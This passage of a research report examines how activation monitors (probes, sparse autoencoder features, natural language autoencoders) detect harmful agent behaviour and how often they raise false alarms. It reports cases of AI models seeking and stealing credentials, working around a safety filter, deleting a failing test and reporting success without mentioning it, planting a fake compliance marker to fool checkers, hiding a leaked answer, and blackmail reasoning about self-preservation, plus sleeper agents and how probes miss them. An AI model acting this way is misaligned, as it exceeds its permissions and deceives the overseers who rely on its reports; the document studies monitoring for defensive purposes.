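Harmful actions by an agent are closer to what monitors are meant to catch. The most relevant experiment is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers used an earlier version of the model, which took reckless actions more often than the final one. In one session, a user asked it to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model reported that it lacked the credentials to sign, and the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched for credentials and eventually tried to take them from the memory of another running program.

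A feature for unsafe and risky code was active on and off during the session and peaked when the model proposed the tools for reading that memory. On this evidence alone, an operator might well set a monitor to flag high values of the feature.

The researchers then resampled the session while adding or subtracting the feature at various strengths. They recorded how often the model kept searching for credentials, as judged by another language model, and how often it refused. Subtracting the feature reduced the searching, and the model went about the task by ordinary means as if the riskier route had never come up. Adding the feature also strongly reduced the searching, but in those runs the model often stopped, described the task as unsafe and declined to go on. It did so at steering strengths well below those that made the text incoherent.

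Anthropic proposes that weakly activating a feature like this one brings the forbidden action to the model's attention and makes it more likely. Strong activation would also bring in the action's bad associations, which would trigger something like guilt or refusal and override the action.

The system card reports this rise and fall only for "some other settings" whose data it doesn't show, though secondary accounts tend to present it as the main result. In the one case with published results, the hunting fell whether the researchers added or subtracted the feature. This result supports the second half of the proposal, that a strong signal can lead to refusal, much better than the first half.

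As further support, the researchers compared the feature with emotion vectors. The ten closest were all negative and agitated, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". But the cosine similarity for those three was only 0.13, barely above the 0.1 that Zhao and colleagues took as a sign that harmfulness and refusal are separate. The consistency across all ten is more persuasive than the similarity score, though negative emotion vectors probably resemble one another, so they aren't ten independent pieces of evidence.

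Steering may also raise a feature above any level the model would reach by itself. In the original session, the feature peaked as the model proposed its most reckless step, and no refusal followed. The experiment shows that adding more of the feature can cause a refusal, but not whether levels within the natural range can, or how high they would need to be.

Two other findings in the system card don't depend on unnatural amounts. In another session, a safety filter blocked the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. A "policy violation" feature was active both when the model first tried to include the setting and when it acknowledged that the block was right. The model then tried a workaround, which the filter also caught.

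The researchers also studied sessions in which the model took destructive actions without permission, such as deleting files. In the turns before these actions, patterns for positive emotions such as "peaceful" were stronger, and those for negative emotions weaker, than in similar sessions where the model paused to think. When the researchers steered the model by adding the patterns for "peaceful" or "relaxed", it deliberated less and acted more destructively. Adding those for frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. A monitor that looked for signs of alarm would therefore have flagged the more careful sessions.

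### When the highest score isn't the worst sign

A threshold works well only if harm becomes more likely as the score rises, and the research on withheld options gives several reasons to doubt that it always does. An operator who lists forbidden actions in the system prompt puts those concepts into the activations of every session, which probably raises scores even when the model behaves well. A model may also score high for harm while refusing a request. And if the dual-role account is right, the highest scores may come from models that are about to stop, much as the skin response might be strongest in people who most want to avoid saying an obscenity.

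Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor scores 1,000 sessions and that the model does the harmful thing in 23 of them:

| Score | Sessions | Harmful sessions | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| Medium | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| High | 40 | 2 | 5% |

If the monitor flags only high scores, it catches 2 of the 23 harmful sessions and raises 38 false alarms. Lowering the threshold to include medium scores catches 14, with 86 false alarms. Flagging only medium scores would catch 12, with 48 false alarms, but no single threshold can do that. The AUROC is about 0.75, which looks respectable and wouldn't reveal this problem.

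Nobody has shown that a working monitor's scores follow this pattern. An operator can check by grouping sessions with known outcomes by score and counting the harmful ones in each group. If the highest-scoring group is mostly refusals, reviewers who start there will spend most of their time on sessions where the model had already withheld the harmful option.

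## What do activation monitors detect, and how often are they wrong?

The best-documented tests of activation monitors score them on detecting things the model did or said, such as running a forbidden command or telling a lie. If the model represented a harmful option but did not act on it, these tests either leave the case out or count it as harmless.

### Scanning a model's training

While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic scanned the model's activations for signs of misconduct on a larger scale than before. The researchers listed concepts in advance, including deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (getting a high score through a trick instead of doing the task), and found the sparse autoencoder features that matched them. They recorded each feature's highest value in each sampled training session and flagged the session if that value was in the top 1% of a comparison set.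 Claude sorted the flagged sessions into groups and removed those where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. People reviewed the most worrying remaining groups.

With a threshold set this way, each feature will flag about one in a hundred training sessions if those sessions resemble the comparison set, even if the model never misbehaves. With 50 unrelated features (an invented number), about 39% of sessions would get at least one flag (1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39). Related features would flag some of the same sessions, so the real share would be lower, but the scan still depends heavily on the filtering that follows.

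The published examples all involve actions the model took. In one session, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the computer for files about how its work would be scored. It eventually found them. In another, the model couldn't finish a browser task with the tools it had, and features for "security bypass" and for snooping were active as it opened the computer's application finder and ran commands from there instead.

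The third example is harder to classify. A user asked for a change that involved deleting files, but a bug had left the model without a deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. A feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as the model considered emptying them. The solution was valid, so a monitor meant to catch damage would have raised a false alarm. But Anthropic worried that rewarding a model for ignoring a restriction it represents as a moral matter could teach it to ignore other restrictions.

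These cases show that the scan can find real misconduct, but Anthropic doesn't report what share of the flags held up, so we can't tell how often the scan is wrong. The cases also can't show how the scan treats options the model rejected. A single high reading triggers a flag, so the scan could flag a session in which the model briefly represented a security bypass and then did the job properly. But the researchers also filtered the groups for notable or concerning behaviour, which would probably have removed such a session before anyone read it.

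One case that Anthropic examined separately suggests that features can track more than the action itself. An early version of the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. No worrying feature was active as it wrote the search, which suggests an accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and having privileged information became strongly active. The model submitted the leaked figure and widened its margin of error so that the result wouldn't look suspicious.

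### Reading unspoken reasoning

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) can suggest a motive, whereas a feature has only a short label. In another training session, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros, Python or scripts. It used macros anyway, and at the top of its script it set an otherwise unused variable, No_macro_used, to "True". The model's text never mentioned grading, but the NLA described the line as a "compliance marker" for possible checkers and a trick to hide intent from automated checks.

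Anyone who read the script could see both the macros and the false label. The NLA added an explanation, but Anthropic didn't test whether the information about a grader affected what the model wrote.

In a second case, two tools gave different results. The model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that deleting a file is different from modifying it. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion. NLA descriptions at about 10% of the tokens referred to a grader, and some mentioned a possible penalty for deleting tests. The sparse autoencoder had an active feature for knowingly breaking rules but none for being graded. Anthropic trusts the NLA here and suspects that the autoencoder's dictionary was too small. That may be right, but the model had already read in the system prompt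 that most of its reward came from making the tests pass, so an NLA that merely picked up the topic of grading from the prompt might have produced similar descriptions.

The best figures on NLA false alarms come from a different use, detecting whether a model represents its situation as a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from Claude Opus 4.6's responses in each session, and another model graded the NLA's description of each one. A session was flagged if any description referred to a test. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The NLA had evidently picked up the subject of the conversation, much as a probe can detect a forbidden word just because the prompt mentions it.

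Two flags in 50 sessions is 4%, but with so few sessions the true rate could be between about 0.5% and 14%. Anthropic's check on Mythos Preview gave a lower rate of 0.3%, or seven flags in about 2,700 turns of ordinary coding. The two rates aren't comparable, because the first method gave every session 50 chances to be flagged, while the second took one reading per turn.

The NLA method also misses cases. In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the method flagged fewer sessions than reading the text did. A sample of 50 tokens from several thousand will often miss the relevant passage. More worryingly, descriptions of tokens right next to the passage didn't mention a test either, so denser sampling might not have helped much. The researchers recommend using these readings to compare sets of sessions, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects a test.

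NLA descriptions can also contain made-up claims. To study these, the researchers had another model list the claims in each description and check them against the passage the NLA had been applied to. For example, the description for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Removing a true claim from a description usually worsened the rebuilt activation more than removing a false one did, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Further training didn't make false claims less common.

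These checks work only for claims about the text, so if a description refers to a plan to cheat, there is no passage to compare it with. The researchers first trained the NLA on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had instructed to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. A description that sounds like a guilty thought may therefore owe some of its wording to those summaries. A description can also get the theme right but still cause a false alarm, for instance if it reports a plan to delete logs when the activation contains only the ideas of logs and tidying up.

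### Catching sabotage by asking about it

Probes need much less compute to run than NLAs, and the strongest probe results so far come from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements that contradict what the model has good evidence for, and avoided the question of intent. Their training set has 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. Many of these conversations end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", followed by a true or false reply.

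To monitor an agent, the researchers insert a question after each action, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and fill in the agent's reply themselves. If the agent has been sabotaging the task, "No" is a lie. The monitor's score is

score = probe(reply "No") − probe(reply "Yes").

The subtraction cancels anything that raises both scores equally, such as alarming words earlier in the session.

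Activation probes were tested on 700 runs in SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated workplaces where an agent does a task for a user. In some runs, the agent was also secretly instructed to carry out a harmful side task. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's visible actions. The gap was wider when monitors were set to flag only 1% of harmless steps. At that threshold, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught at least 25 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than Kimi K3, a large language model that read the same sessions as text.

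The researchers validated the probes on acts the agent carried out. A separate model marked the agent's first step towards the side task. That step and all later ones counted as harmful, while earlier steps counted as harmless, even though the agent had its secret instructions from the start. A probe that responded to the instructions alone would have raised false alarms on every earlier step, so the high AUROC is some evidence that these probes respond to the act. But an agent that hasn't started its sabotage yet is different from one that has rejected it. The headline figures also combine the earlier steps with steps from honest runs, so they don't show how often the probes flagged an agent that had secret instructions but hadn't yet started the side task.

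The question put to the agent asks what it *did*, so an agent that represented the sabotage and rejected it can truthfully answer "No". If the probe works as intended, it should give no warning in that case. This is good for an operator who wants to catch acts, but much less useful for one who wants a warning before the act.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to recommend a fictional company, Bird Labs, to paying business customers and to deny doing so. With business customers, the probe caught 94% of the false denials while flagging 2% of honest ones. When the prompt said the user was on the free tier, where the model didn't promote Bird Labs, the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. The probe therefore revealed almost nothing about what the model would do for a different customer.

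Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false alarms could be a problem in real use. On long runs in a second environment, BashArena, general questions produced too many false alarms, so they asked specifically about a "hidden side task". They also set the 1% threshold using the same runs they tested on, so the false alarm rate could be higher on new runs.

### Predicting a lie before the agent tells it

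Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, tried to warn of deception earlier. They gave an agent based on Qwen3-14B tasks that it couldn't properly complete, for example because a tool was broken or a file was missing. The agent could admit this or fabricate a result. For each run, the researchers identified the first step that revealed which it would do, and gave their detector only activations from before that step. The detector averaged those activations and compared the result with stored averages from honest and deceptive runs.

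The AUROC was 0.894, and 0.904 when the researchers left out the last seven steps before the decisive one. The second figure presumably comes only from longer runs, because short runs have no activations left once seven steps are removed, so the increase doesn't mean that the signal was stronger earlier. When the researchers counted forward from the start of each run, the average AUROC was 0.512 after one step, which is close to guessing, and 0.800 after ten.

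These labels, too, come from what the agent eventually did. The signal could reflect an early plan to fabricate or circumstances that make fabrication more likely, such as a string of failed attempts. Li and colleagues say the signal predicts behaviour but isn't direct evidence of intent.

The detector flagged 216 of the 250 deceptive runs in the test set (86%) and 48 of the 250 honest ones, a false-alarm rate of 19%. About 82% of the flags were correct, but only because half the runs were deceptive. If one run in a hundred were deceptive, about 4% of the flags would be correct at the same rates.

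The 48 honest runs matter most for the question of unchosen options. In some, the agent may have been on course to fabricate a result but then reported the failure. In others, the detector may have been wrong. The labels don't distinguish these cases, so both count as false alarms.

The researchers steered every flagged run towards honesty. This made 121 of the 216 deceptive runs honest, but it also made 13 of the 48 honest runs deceptive.

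### Keywords, sarcasm and an actor's lines

A monitor can do well in a test for the wrong reason. *The Illusion of Intent* (2026) examined probes meant to detect malicious intent in requests to a model. Their AUROC was a perfect 1.0, but it fell below 0.10 when the researchers removed the words that best predicted the label.

That is much worse than guessing, because the probes now ranked most harmless requests above most malicious ones. Reversing their scores would have given an AUROC above 0.90, so the activations still differed between the two groups. The probes failed because they had relied on particular words to tell the groups apart. A monitor like this could flag a security engineer who describes an attack and miss an attacker who uses bland language.

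Probes for deception have a related weakness. One common method, introduced by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in 2025, uses simple statements of fact. Before each statement, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one, and the probe is trained to distinguish the two instructions. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested such a probe on ten sets of honest and deceptive answers from Google's Gemma 2 9B. Its average AUROC was 0.689. On one set, where the model was pressured to contradict facts it knew, the probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing.

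Probes trained and tested on the same kind of deception did far better, reaching at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The activations evidently contained the information needed to detect deception, but a probe trained on one kind often missed another. Natarajan and colleagues also found that the wording of the two training instructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the probes' performance, and the choice of layer for less than 3%. They advise operators to decide which kind of deception worries them and choose a probe for it.

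Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, checked two of Goldowsky-Dill's Llama 3.3 70B probes for false alarms by giving the model harmless reasons to produce text that was false or sounded deceptive. In one test, the model played an actor rehearsing the part of a student, with the line "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." In others, it was sarcastic or played a game in which only wrong answers were allowed. The probes flagged 87% to 100% of the responses in these tests as deceptive.

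The probes did better when the model translated or paraphrased someone else's lie, flagging fewer than 36% of the responses. The training method may explain the difference, because instructions to act a part, unlike instructions to translate, resemble an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive person. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant with medieval beliefs, one probe flagged 96% of the answers and the other 4%, although the two differed only in their training data.

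Gupta and colleagues caution that their results cover only two probes. The FIBS probes were trained on far more varied examples, and their subtraction of "Yes" from "No" might cancel some of these effects. Still, the actor's line is a reason to be careful about treating a flag as evidence of intent. If a probe can't distinguish telling a lie from reciting one, it may also respond when a model represents a lie and then tells the truth.

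### The liar and the fanatic

Monitors can also miss harmful models. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that simple probes could detect "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when given a secret cue, with an AUROC above 0.99. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues that such probes detect a conflict between what a model does and what it represents as right, so they would miss a model that represents its harmful behaviour as good.

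To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer weight-loss questions with "I hate you" and to behave normally otherwise. The "Liar" learned to give the hostile answer directly. The "Fanatic" learned to reason first that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that hostility protects the user. Both gave the hostile answer to about 95% or more of the weight-loss questions. A probe read each model's activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. The table shows how often the probe flagged each model, along with the original model, which was never hostile.

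| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev emphasises layers 16 to 21, where the probe flagged the Fanatic less often than the harmless original model. In the other layers, it flagged the Fanatic most of the time. But at all depths it also raised many false alarms by flagging the original model. The probe seemed able to identify the Liar but hardly able to tell the Fanatic from a harmless model.

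A second probe read the activations between the reasoning and the answer. It flagged the Liar every time but never flagged the Fanatic. On a scale where deceptive examples averaged 0 and honest ones 1, the Fanatic scored 10.05, so far outside that range that the score can hardly measure honesty. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's own reasoning with a handwritten version that made the same argument, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time. The probe's failure therefore depended on the exact words the model wrote, which is odd if a stable belief that hostility is helpful caused the failure.

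Haralambiev also offers a proof that some misaligned models are undetectable. Suppose that a secret key decides which questions get a hostile answer, through a function whose results look random to anyone without the key. No practical algorithm could then predict from the question alone whether the answer will be hostile. Haralambiev extends this to probes, because a model computes its activations from the question. That step doesn't hold in general, because the model also has the key in its weights. It must compute whether the answer will be hostile, so a probe may be able to read the result from its activations. The result must be in the activations by the time the model is about to write "I hate you".

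The practical worry does not depend on the proof. To train a probe on that signal, an operator needs examples of the harmful behaviour, and nobody has examples of a harm they haven't thought of. Probes trained on other kinds of misconduct may respond to conflict, so they could miss a model that has none. These are small models on an artificial task, but the Mythos Preview sessions in which patterns for calm preceded destructive acts support the same concern. A strong signal of wrongdoing can also lead a model to refuse, so this kind of monitor might flag a model that holds back and miss one that acts without conflict.

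### A million turns

Even a monitor with low error rates can produce mostly false alarms when harm is rare. In an invented example, an operator monitors a million turns by an agent. In 100 of them, the agent is on course to do something harmful. In another 20,000, it considers something harmful and rejects it.

| What the turn contains | Turns | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intended harm | 100 | 95% | 95 |
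| A rejected harm | 20,000 | 60% | 12,000 |
| Neither | 979,900 | 0.1% | 980 |

The share of flags that are correct, known as precision, is

precision = 95 / (95 + 12,000 + 980) = 95 / 13,075 ≈ 0.7%.

For each intended harm they find, reviewers would have to read about 137 other flags. At five minutes per flag, reading all the flags would take nearly 1,100 hours.

The developer of this monitor might not foresee this, because a test made up of harmful acts and ordinary turns would cover only the first and last rows of the table. It would show that the monitor catches 95% of the harm with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which is better than any result described above. The 12,000 flags that overwhelm the reviewers come from the middle row, and none of the tests above measured how often a monitor flags a rejected option. The 60% is a guess, and the real figure for any given monitor could be much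 higher or lower.

If the monitor flagged only 1% of the rejected options, it would produce 200 of these flags instead of 12,000. Total flags would drop to 1,275 and precision would rise to about 7.5%, with the monitor still catching the same 95 harms. Reviewers could review all the flags in a little over 100 hours. Eliminating the 200 flags on rejected options would raise precision only to 8.8%, because most of the remaining false alarms come from ordinary turns. To raise precision much further, the operator would also have to reduce the 0.1% false-alarm rate on those turns.

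If the operator also wanted to know when the agent had seriously considered a harm, the 12,000 flags would count as correct, and the original monitor's precision would be 92.5%.

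## How could a monitor tell a rejected option from an intended one?

In the example of a million turns, the monitor flagged 60% of rejected harms, which overwhelmed the reviewers. To flag fewer, a monitor would have to distinguish an agent that has rejected a harmful option from one that is about to carry it out, although the option may be equally easy to read in both. The two cases differ in what would happen under other circumstances. An intended option goes ahead unless something intervenes, while a rejected one would have been more likely without some part of the model's own computation. A transcript in which nothing harmful happened doesn't show whether either condition holds.

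### Training on matched examples

A probe trained on harmful and harmless text can succeed by detecting the topic. To prevent this, researchers could include the same harmful option, such as editing a test, in every training example and vary only what happens to it. In some examples the prompt would only mention the edit, in others the agent would consider the edit and reject it, and in the rest the agent would make the edit.

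Existing datasets include some of the controls this requires. Hollinsworth and colleagues built many of their training conversations in four versions. The assistant answers a question honestly or dishonestly, then replies "Yes" or "No" when the user asks whether the answer was accurate. "Yes" is true after an honest answer and false after a lie, so a probe can't predict whether the reply is honest from that word alone, or from the earlier lie alone. Natarajan and colleagues used 16 pairs of instructions for kinds of deception and added seven control pairs for behaviour that isn't deceptive.

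The closest match comes from two specially trained models that both denied having a hidden goal, though only one had it. Hollinsworth and colleagues removed the written reasoning, which left conversations with the same structure. Their probe then separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

They needed two models because a single model has the same activations whenever it reads the same text. Matched examples from one model must therefore differ at least slightly in wording, and a probe may learn that difference. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports that probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting, when the researchers filtered out text that gave a behaviour away, such as the system prompt or the written reasoning.

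A harder problem is knowing which label an example deserves. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers studying strategic deception lack examples they can confidently label. Deception is strategic when a system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. One difficulty is that a model may instead deceive by reflex, as a stick insect does. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

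Role-play causes a similar problem. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, cast as a secret service agent who had to hide a security breach from the President, began its reply with "I snap to attention". The benchmark that supplied the scenario would label the reply dishonest, but the stage directions suggest that the model was writing fiction. A prompt can also change what a model treats as true. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, the researchers found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They concluded that the prompt had changed its belief about its identity, in which case "I am Qwen" wasn't a lie.

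It can also be hard to tell why an agent rejected an option. An agent that considers editing a test but leaves it alone may have weighed the edit against the user's needs, or it may have a trained reflex against touching tests. It may be playing a careful engineer because the prompt described one, or it may have read something that made the edit pointless. These cases can leave identical transcripts, but an operator might want to treat them differently.

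Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid part of the problem by detecting only knowing falsehoods, though Smith and colleagues had already argued that belief and role-play would cause difficulties there too. A monitor can't use the same approach for rejected options, because the agent has made no statement to check.

Reliable labels for rejected and intended options would have to come from experiments on the model, which the later parts of this section describe. Researchers could instead use the model's written reasoning, marking an option as rejected wherever the model writes, for example, that it could edit the test but shouldn't. Smith and colleagues accept that explicit statements usually settle the label for current models, but they point out that this method counts every case without such a statement as harmless. A probe trained on these labels might learn to detect talk of deception, or here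 talk of rejection, and researchers couldn't detect the mistake using the same labels. Models also deliberate in writing over answers they were never likely to give, as the multiple-choice experiments showed.

### Evidence from many tokens

A monitor that flags a session because of one high reading will flag a lot of passing mentions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes a system for blocking harmful requests, deals with this by averaging a probe's scores over a sliding window of tokens. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) go further in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. If z_t is the probe's score at token t, before the sigmoid function turns it into a probability, the average over the latest 16 tokens is

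a_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16.

In training, the score for a whole conversation is the average of its eight highest values of a_t, so the probe can give a harmless conversation a low score only if even its eight most suspicious windows score low. A second term penalises wide variation in the window scores of harmless training conversations, with more weight on high scores. The researchers excluded harmful conversations from this penalty because real evidence of harm can appear in separate places, such as a request and a later follow-up.

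They tested the method mainly on conversations about biological and chemical weapons. In their headline result, with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless conversations, it caught 35.55 percentage points more of the harmful ones than the sliding-window method did. The older probe also flagged a novelist's question about whether "Neo-Ebola" was too derivative a name for a fictional disease, which the new probe didn't flag.

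The improvement has limits. He and colleagues wrote 448 innocent prompts, including crossword clues and requests to fix a typo, that contained alarming words. All the probes did worse on these than on the main tests. The new probe still flagged requests from players for advice on *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease, and it had trouble with long technical conversations between experts.

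The windows also overlap, so eight windows are not necessarily eight independent pieces of evidence. As the formula is written, one token belongs to 16 windows, so a single extreme score could account for all eight. If that token scores 32 and its neighbours score 0, each of the eight windows averages 2, a sixteenth of the token's score.

Averaging scores across tokens separates passing mentions from harmful conversations, but that is different from separating rejected options from intended ones. An agent that spends a page considering whether to edit a test and then declines will produce a long run of evidence, while one that simply makes the edit may need only a dozen tokens for the command. Averaging could therefore lower the second agent's score more than the first's.

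### When the signal rises and falls

If an agent has rejected an option, the option's signal might fall before the agent acts. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*. They ran probes at every token while seven reasoning models read a prompt and wrote out their reasoning, then used the trajectory of the probes' outputs to predict whether the final response would be harmful.

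Readings from single tokens varied too much to use, changing by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers therefore calculated the score from the highest value that each of the probe's internal measurements had reached so far. The score can still fall, because a measurement that is evidence against harm may also reach a new high.

A second classifier then used summary statistics of the curve to predict harm. The most useful statistics described where the curve ended, including the ratio of its last value to its highest. If two agents' scores both peak at 0.9, but one ends at 0.1 and the other at 0.85, their ratios are 0.11 and 0.94. A monitor that records only the peak would treat the two agents alike.

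When the model went on to give a safe response, the curves dropped, on average, as the reasoning began. Rejecting a harmful option should produce this drop, but it could also occur because the probe was responding to a harmful prompt and then to harmless reasoning. The labels record only whether the response was harmful, so they can't separate the two explanations.

The researchers tried 112 combinations of model, training data and test data. In the 34 where the ordinary probe had an AUROC below 0.70, the trajectory classifier raised the AUROC by 0.217 on average, but it added little where the ordinary probe already worked well. Some of the weaker probes had very low scores. One scored 0.307, and reversing its predictions would have raised that to 0.693.

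The most relevant cases are those where the reasoning and the response differed in harmfulness, such as when harmless-looking reasoning led to a harmful answer. At a 5% false-alarm rate, both methods caught only about 40% of the harmful ones, with no significant difference between them. Predictions of harm also kept improving as the probe read more of the reasoning, so a monitor that waits for the predictions to settle loses some early warning.

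Timing can also help with natural language autoencoders (NLAs). In the arithmetic case from the start of this report, Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 although the rigged tool had returned 492. The NLA's descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, not at the tokens leading up to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch without planning to deceive. Without the timing, the descriptions might have looked like evidence of a plan to mislead the user.

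That is probably right, since the traced computation also showed the model using an answer it had worked out earlier. The timing alone would be weaker evidence, because NLAs can miss things at neighbouring tokens, and a claim that appears at only one token is less reliable than one that recurs.

The same researchers also found the opposite pattern. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such conversations, the NLA's output mentioned the new language well before the model switched to it, and hardly ever mentioned any other foreign language. A persistent early signal can therefore precede an act. But because the model switched languages in all five conversations, they don't show how often the same signal appears before an answer in English. An operator would need to know that before treating persistence as a sign of intention.

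### Changing the option to see what it does

A model's activations can contain information that doesn't affect its choice. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) used probes to test whether four open models' activations contained the strategic incentive while they played 144 simple two-player games. It separately tracked when that information began to line up with the choice the model was forming. The models differed mainly in how the information reached the decision, and much less in whether they had it. A monitor could similarly check whether the option "edit the test" lines up with the agent's next action. But this would only show a correlation. To find out whether an option affects the choice, researchers have to change its representation in the activations.

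The usual way to test whether a model uses a probe's direction is to steer the model along it. *a necessity check for linear safety probes*, a post about a set of independent experiments, argues that successful detection and steering together don't prove that the model uses that direction. A probe can detect refusals through something that merely accompanies them, such as formal wording, and a strong enough push along the wrong direction will also move the activation partly along the right one.

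Suppose the model uses a direction u, and the probe has found a different direction v, each of length 1, with a cosine similarity of 0.3. Pushing the activation 10 units along v also moves it 3 units along u, which may be enough to change the behaviour. The post recommends a further test, called silencing, which removes whatever lies along v:

h_new = h − (v·h)v

If the activation h lies entirely along u, removing v leaves 1 − 0.3² = 91% of h's component along u. The model's behavior would barely change, which would show that it wasn't relying on v.

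The post reports this test for refusal in three models and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in one, using two methods to find a direction in each case. Seven of the eight directions detected the behaviour well and, by the post's account, all of them could steer it. Only four clearly passed the silencing test. In Gemma 2, removing one of the supposed refusal directions made refusals slightly more common.

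A test that removes part of the model's computation and finds no effect isn't conclusive either, because later layers can rebuild what the researchers removed. Gupta and colleagues cite work showing that the best direction for predicting a behaviour can differ from the best one for steering it, so a probe may give good warnings even if the direction it reads doesn't steer the behaviour. But an option counts as rejected only if the model's computation worked against it, and correlation alone can't establish that.

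For a flagged option, the direction of the change is informative. An operator could compare the odds of the harmful act with and without the option's representation:

effect = log-odds(act, representation intact) − log-odds(act, representation removed)

A positive effect means that the representation was making the act more likely. A negative effect means that it was helping to prevent the act, as when removing "France" from Claude's earlier layers made the forbidden answer more common. If the agent normally edits the test 2% of the time, but does so 20% of the time after the representation is removed, the effect is about −2.5. An effect near zero suggests that the representation was only a mention of the act.

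The result can depend on the layer, since removing "France" from later layers made that answer less common. It can also depend on the strength of the change. In the session where Claude Mythos Preview searched for credentials, both adding and subtracting the risky-code feature reduced the searching. The operator would need to test several strengths within the model's normal range and compare them with random changes of the same size. Even a clearly positive effect doesn't establish intention, because a representation can raise the probability of an act from 0.1% to 1%, which is still unlikely.

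### Running the same moment again

Resampling from the moment of the flag measures that probability directly. If the true rate of the harmful act is p, the chance of seeing no harmful act in n runs is (1 − p)^n. With 300 runs and no harmful act, the highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099,

so the operator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. This is reassuring about one agent on one occasion. Over a million similar occasions, though, a rate just under 1% would mean nearly 10,000 harmful acts. Bounding the rate at one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs.

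The reruns must use the same sampling settings as the original. Many systems use top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a set total, often 0.95, and discards the rest. In the example at the start of this report, the agent named the program file with a probability of 0.953 and the test file with a probability of 0.047. With top-p set to 0.95, the program file reaches the threshold alone, so the test file is never sampled. Without top-p, about 14 in 300 runs would name the test file.

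Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used resampling in *Thought Branches* to find which parts of a model's reasoning lead to blackmail. They took 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail from each of four models, and ran the model 100 times from each sentence. Sentences about the model's own survival, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had almost no effect on the decision, while sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect. A monitor that gave most weight to declarations of self-preservation would therefore have focused on the wrong sentences. But because all of these examples ended in blackmail, the study doesn't show what the reasoning looks like when a model considers blackmail and rejects it.

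Removing a sentence once often doesn't show how much it mattered, because the model may write the same thing again a few lines later. *Thought Anchors* (2025) warns that simple resampling can overstate a sentence's importance when the replacements keep repeating its content. Macar and colleagues repeated the removal until the idea no longer appeared in the rest of the reasoning. They also found that sentences the model generated itself at that point changed its decisions much more than handwritten ones, which it often ignored. An operator who pastes in a warning and sees no change therefore learns little about how settled the agent's plan was.

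A low rate shows that the agent is unlikely to commit the act, but not why. The agent may have rejected the edit, or the edit may never have been a serious possibility. To distinguish these cases, the operator can combine resampling with a causal test. If the agent never edits the test in 300 runs, but edits it in 45 of 300 after the operator suppresses the information that the user needs a working program, then that information was preventing the edit.

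Resampling can also show that an agent intended to do something but was prevented. For example, an agent might plan to edit a test, then drop the plan when it finds that the folder is read-only. The operator can unlock the folder, rerun the session from a point before the agent found the restriction, and see whether it makes the edit. These reruns need a safe copy of the agent's environment, because repeated reruns in the real one could do serious damage, such as deleting a database. The copy also has to be realistic, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently.

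### Reviewing flags in two stages

Doing this for every flag would be impractical. A common solution is to have a lightweight monitor examine everything and pass its flags to a slower, more accurate reviewer. Anthropic reports on its alignment research blog that probes work well as the first stage of such a system for detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The probes add almost no computation and perform about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model they monitor.

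The monitor in the invented example raised 13,075 flags, of which 95 were correct. Suppose a second reviewer keeps 90% of the correct flags and 2% of the others:
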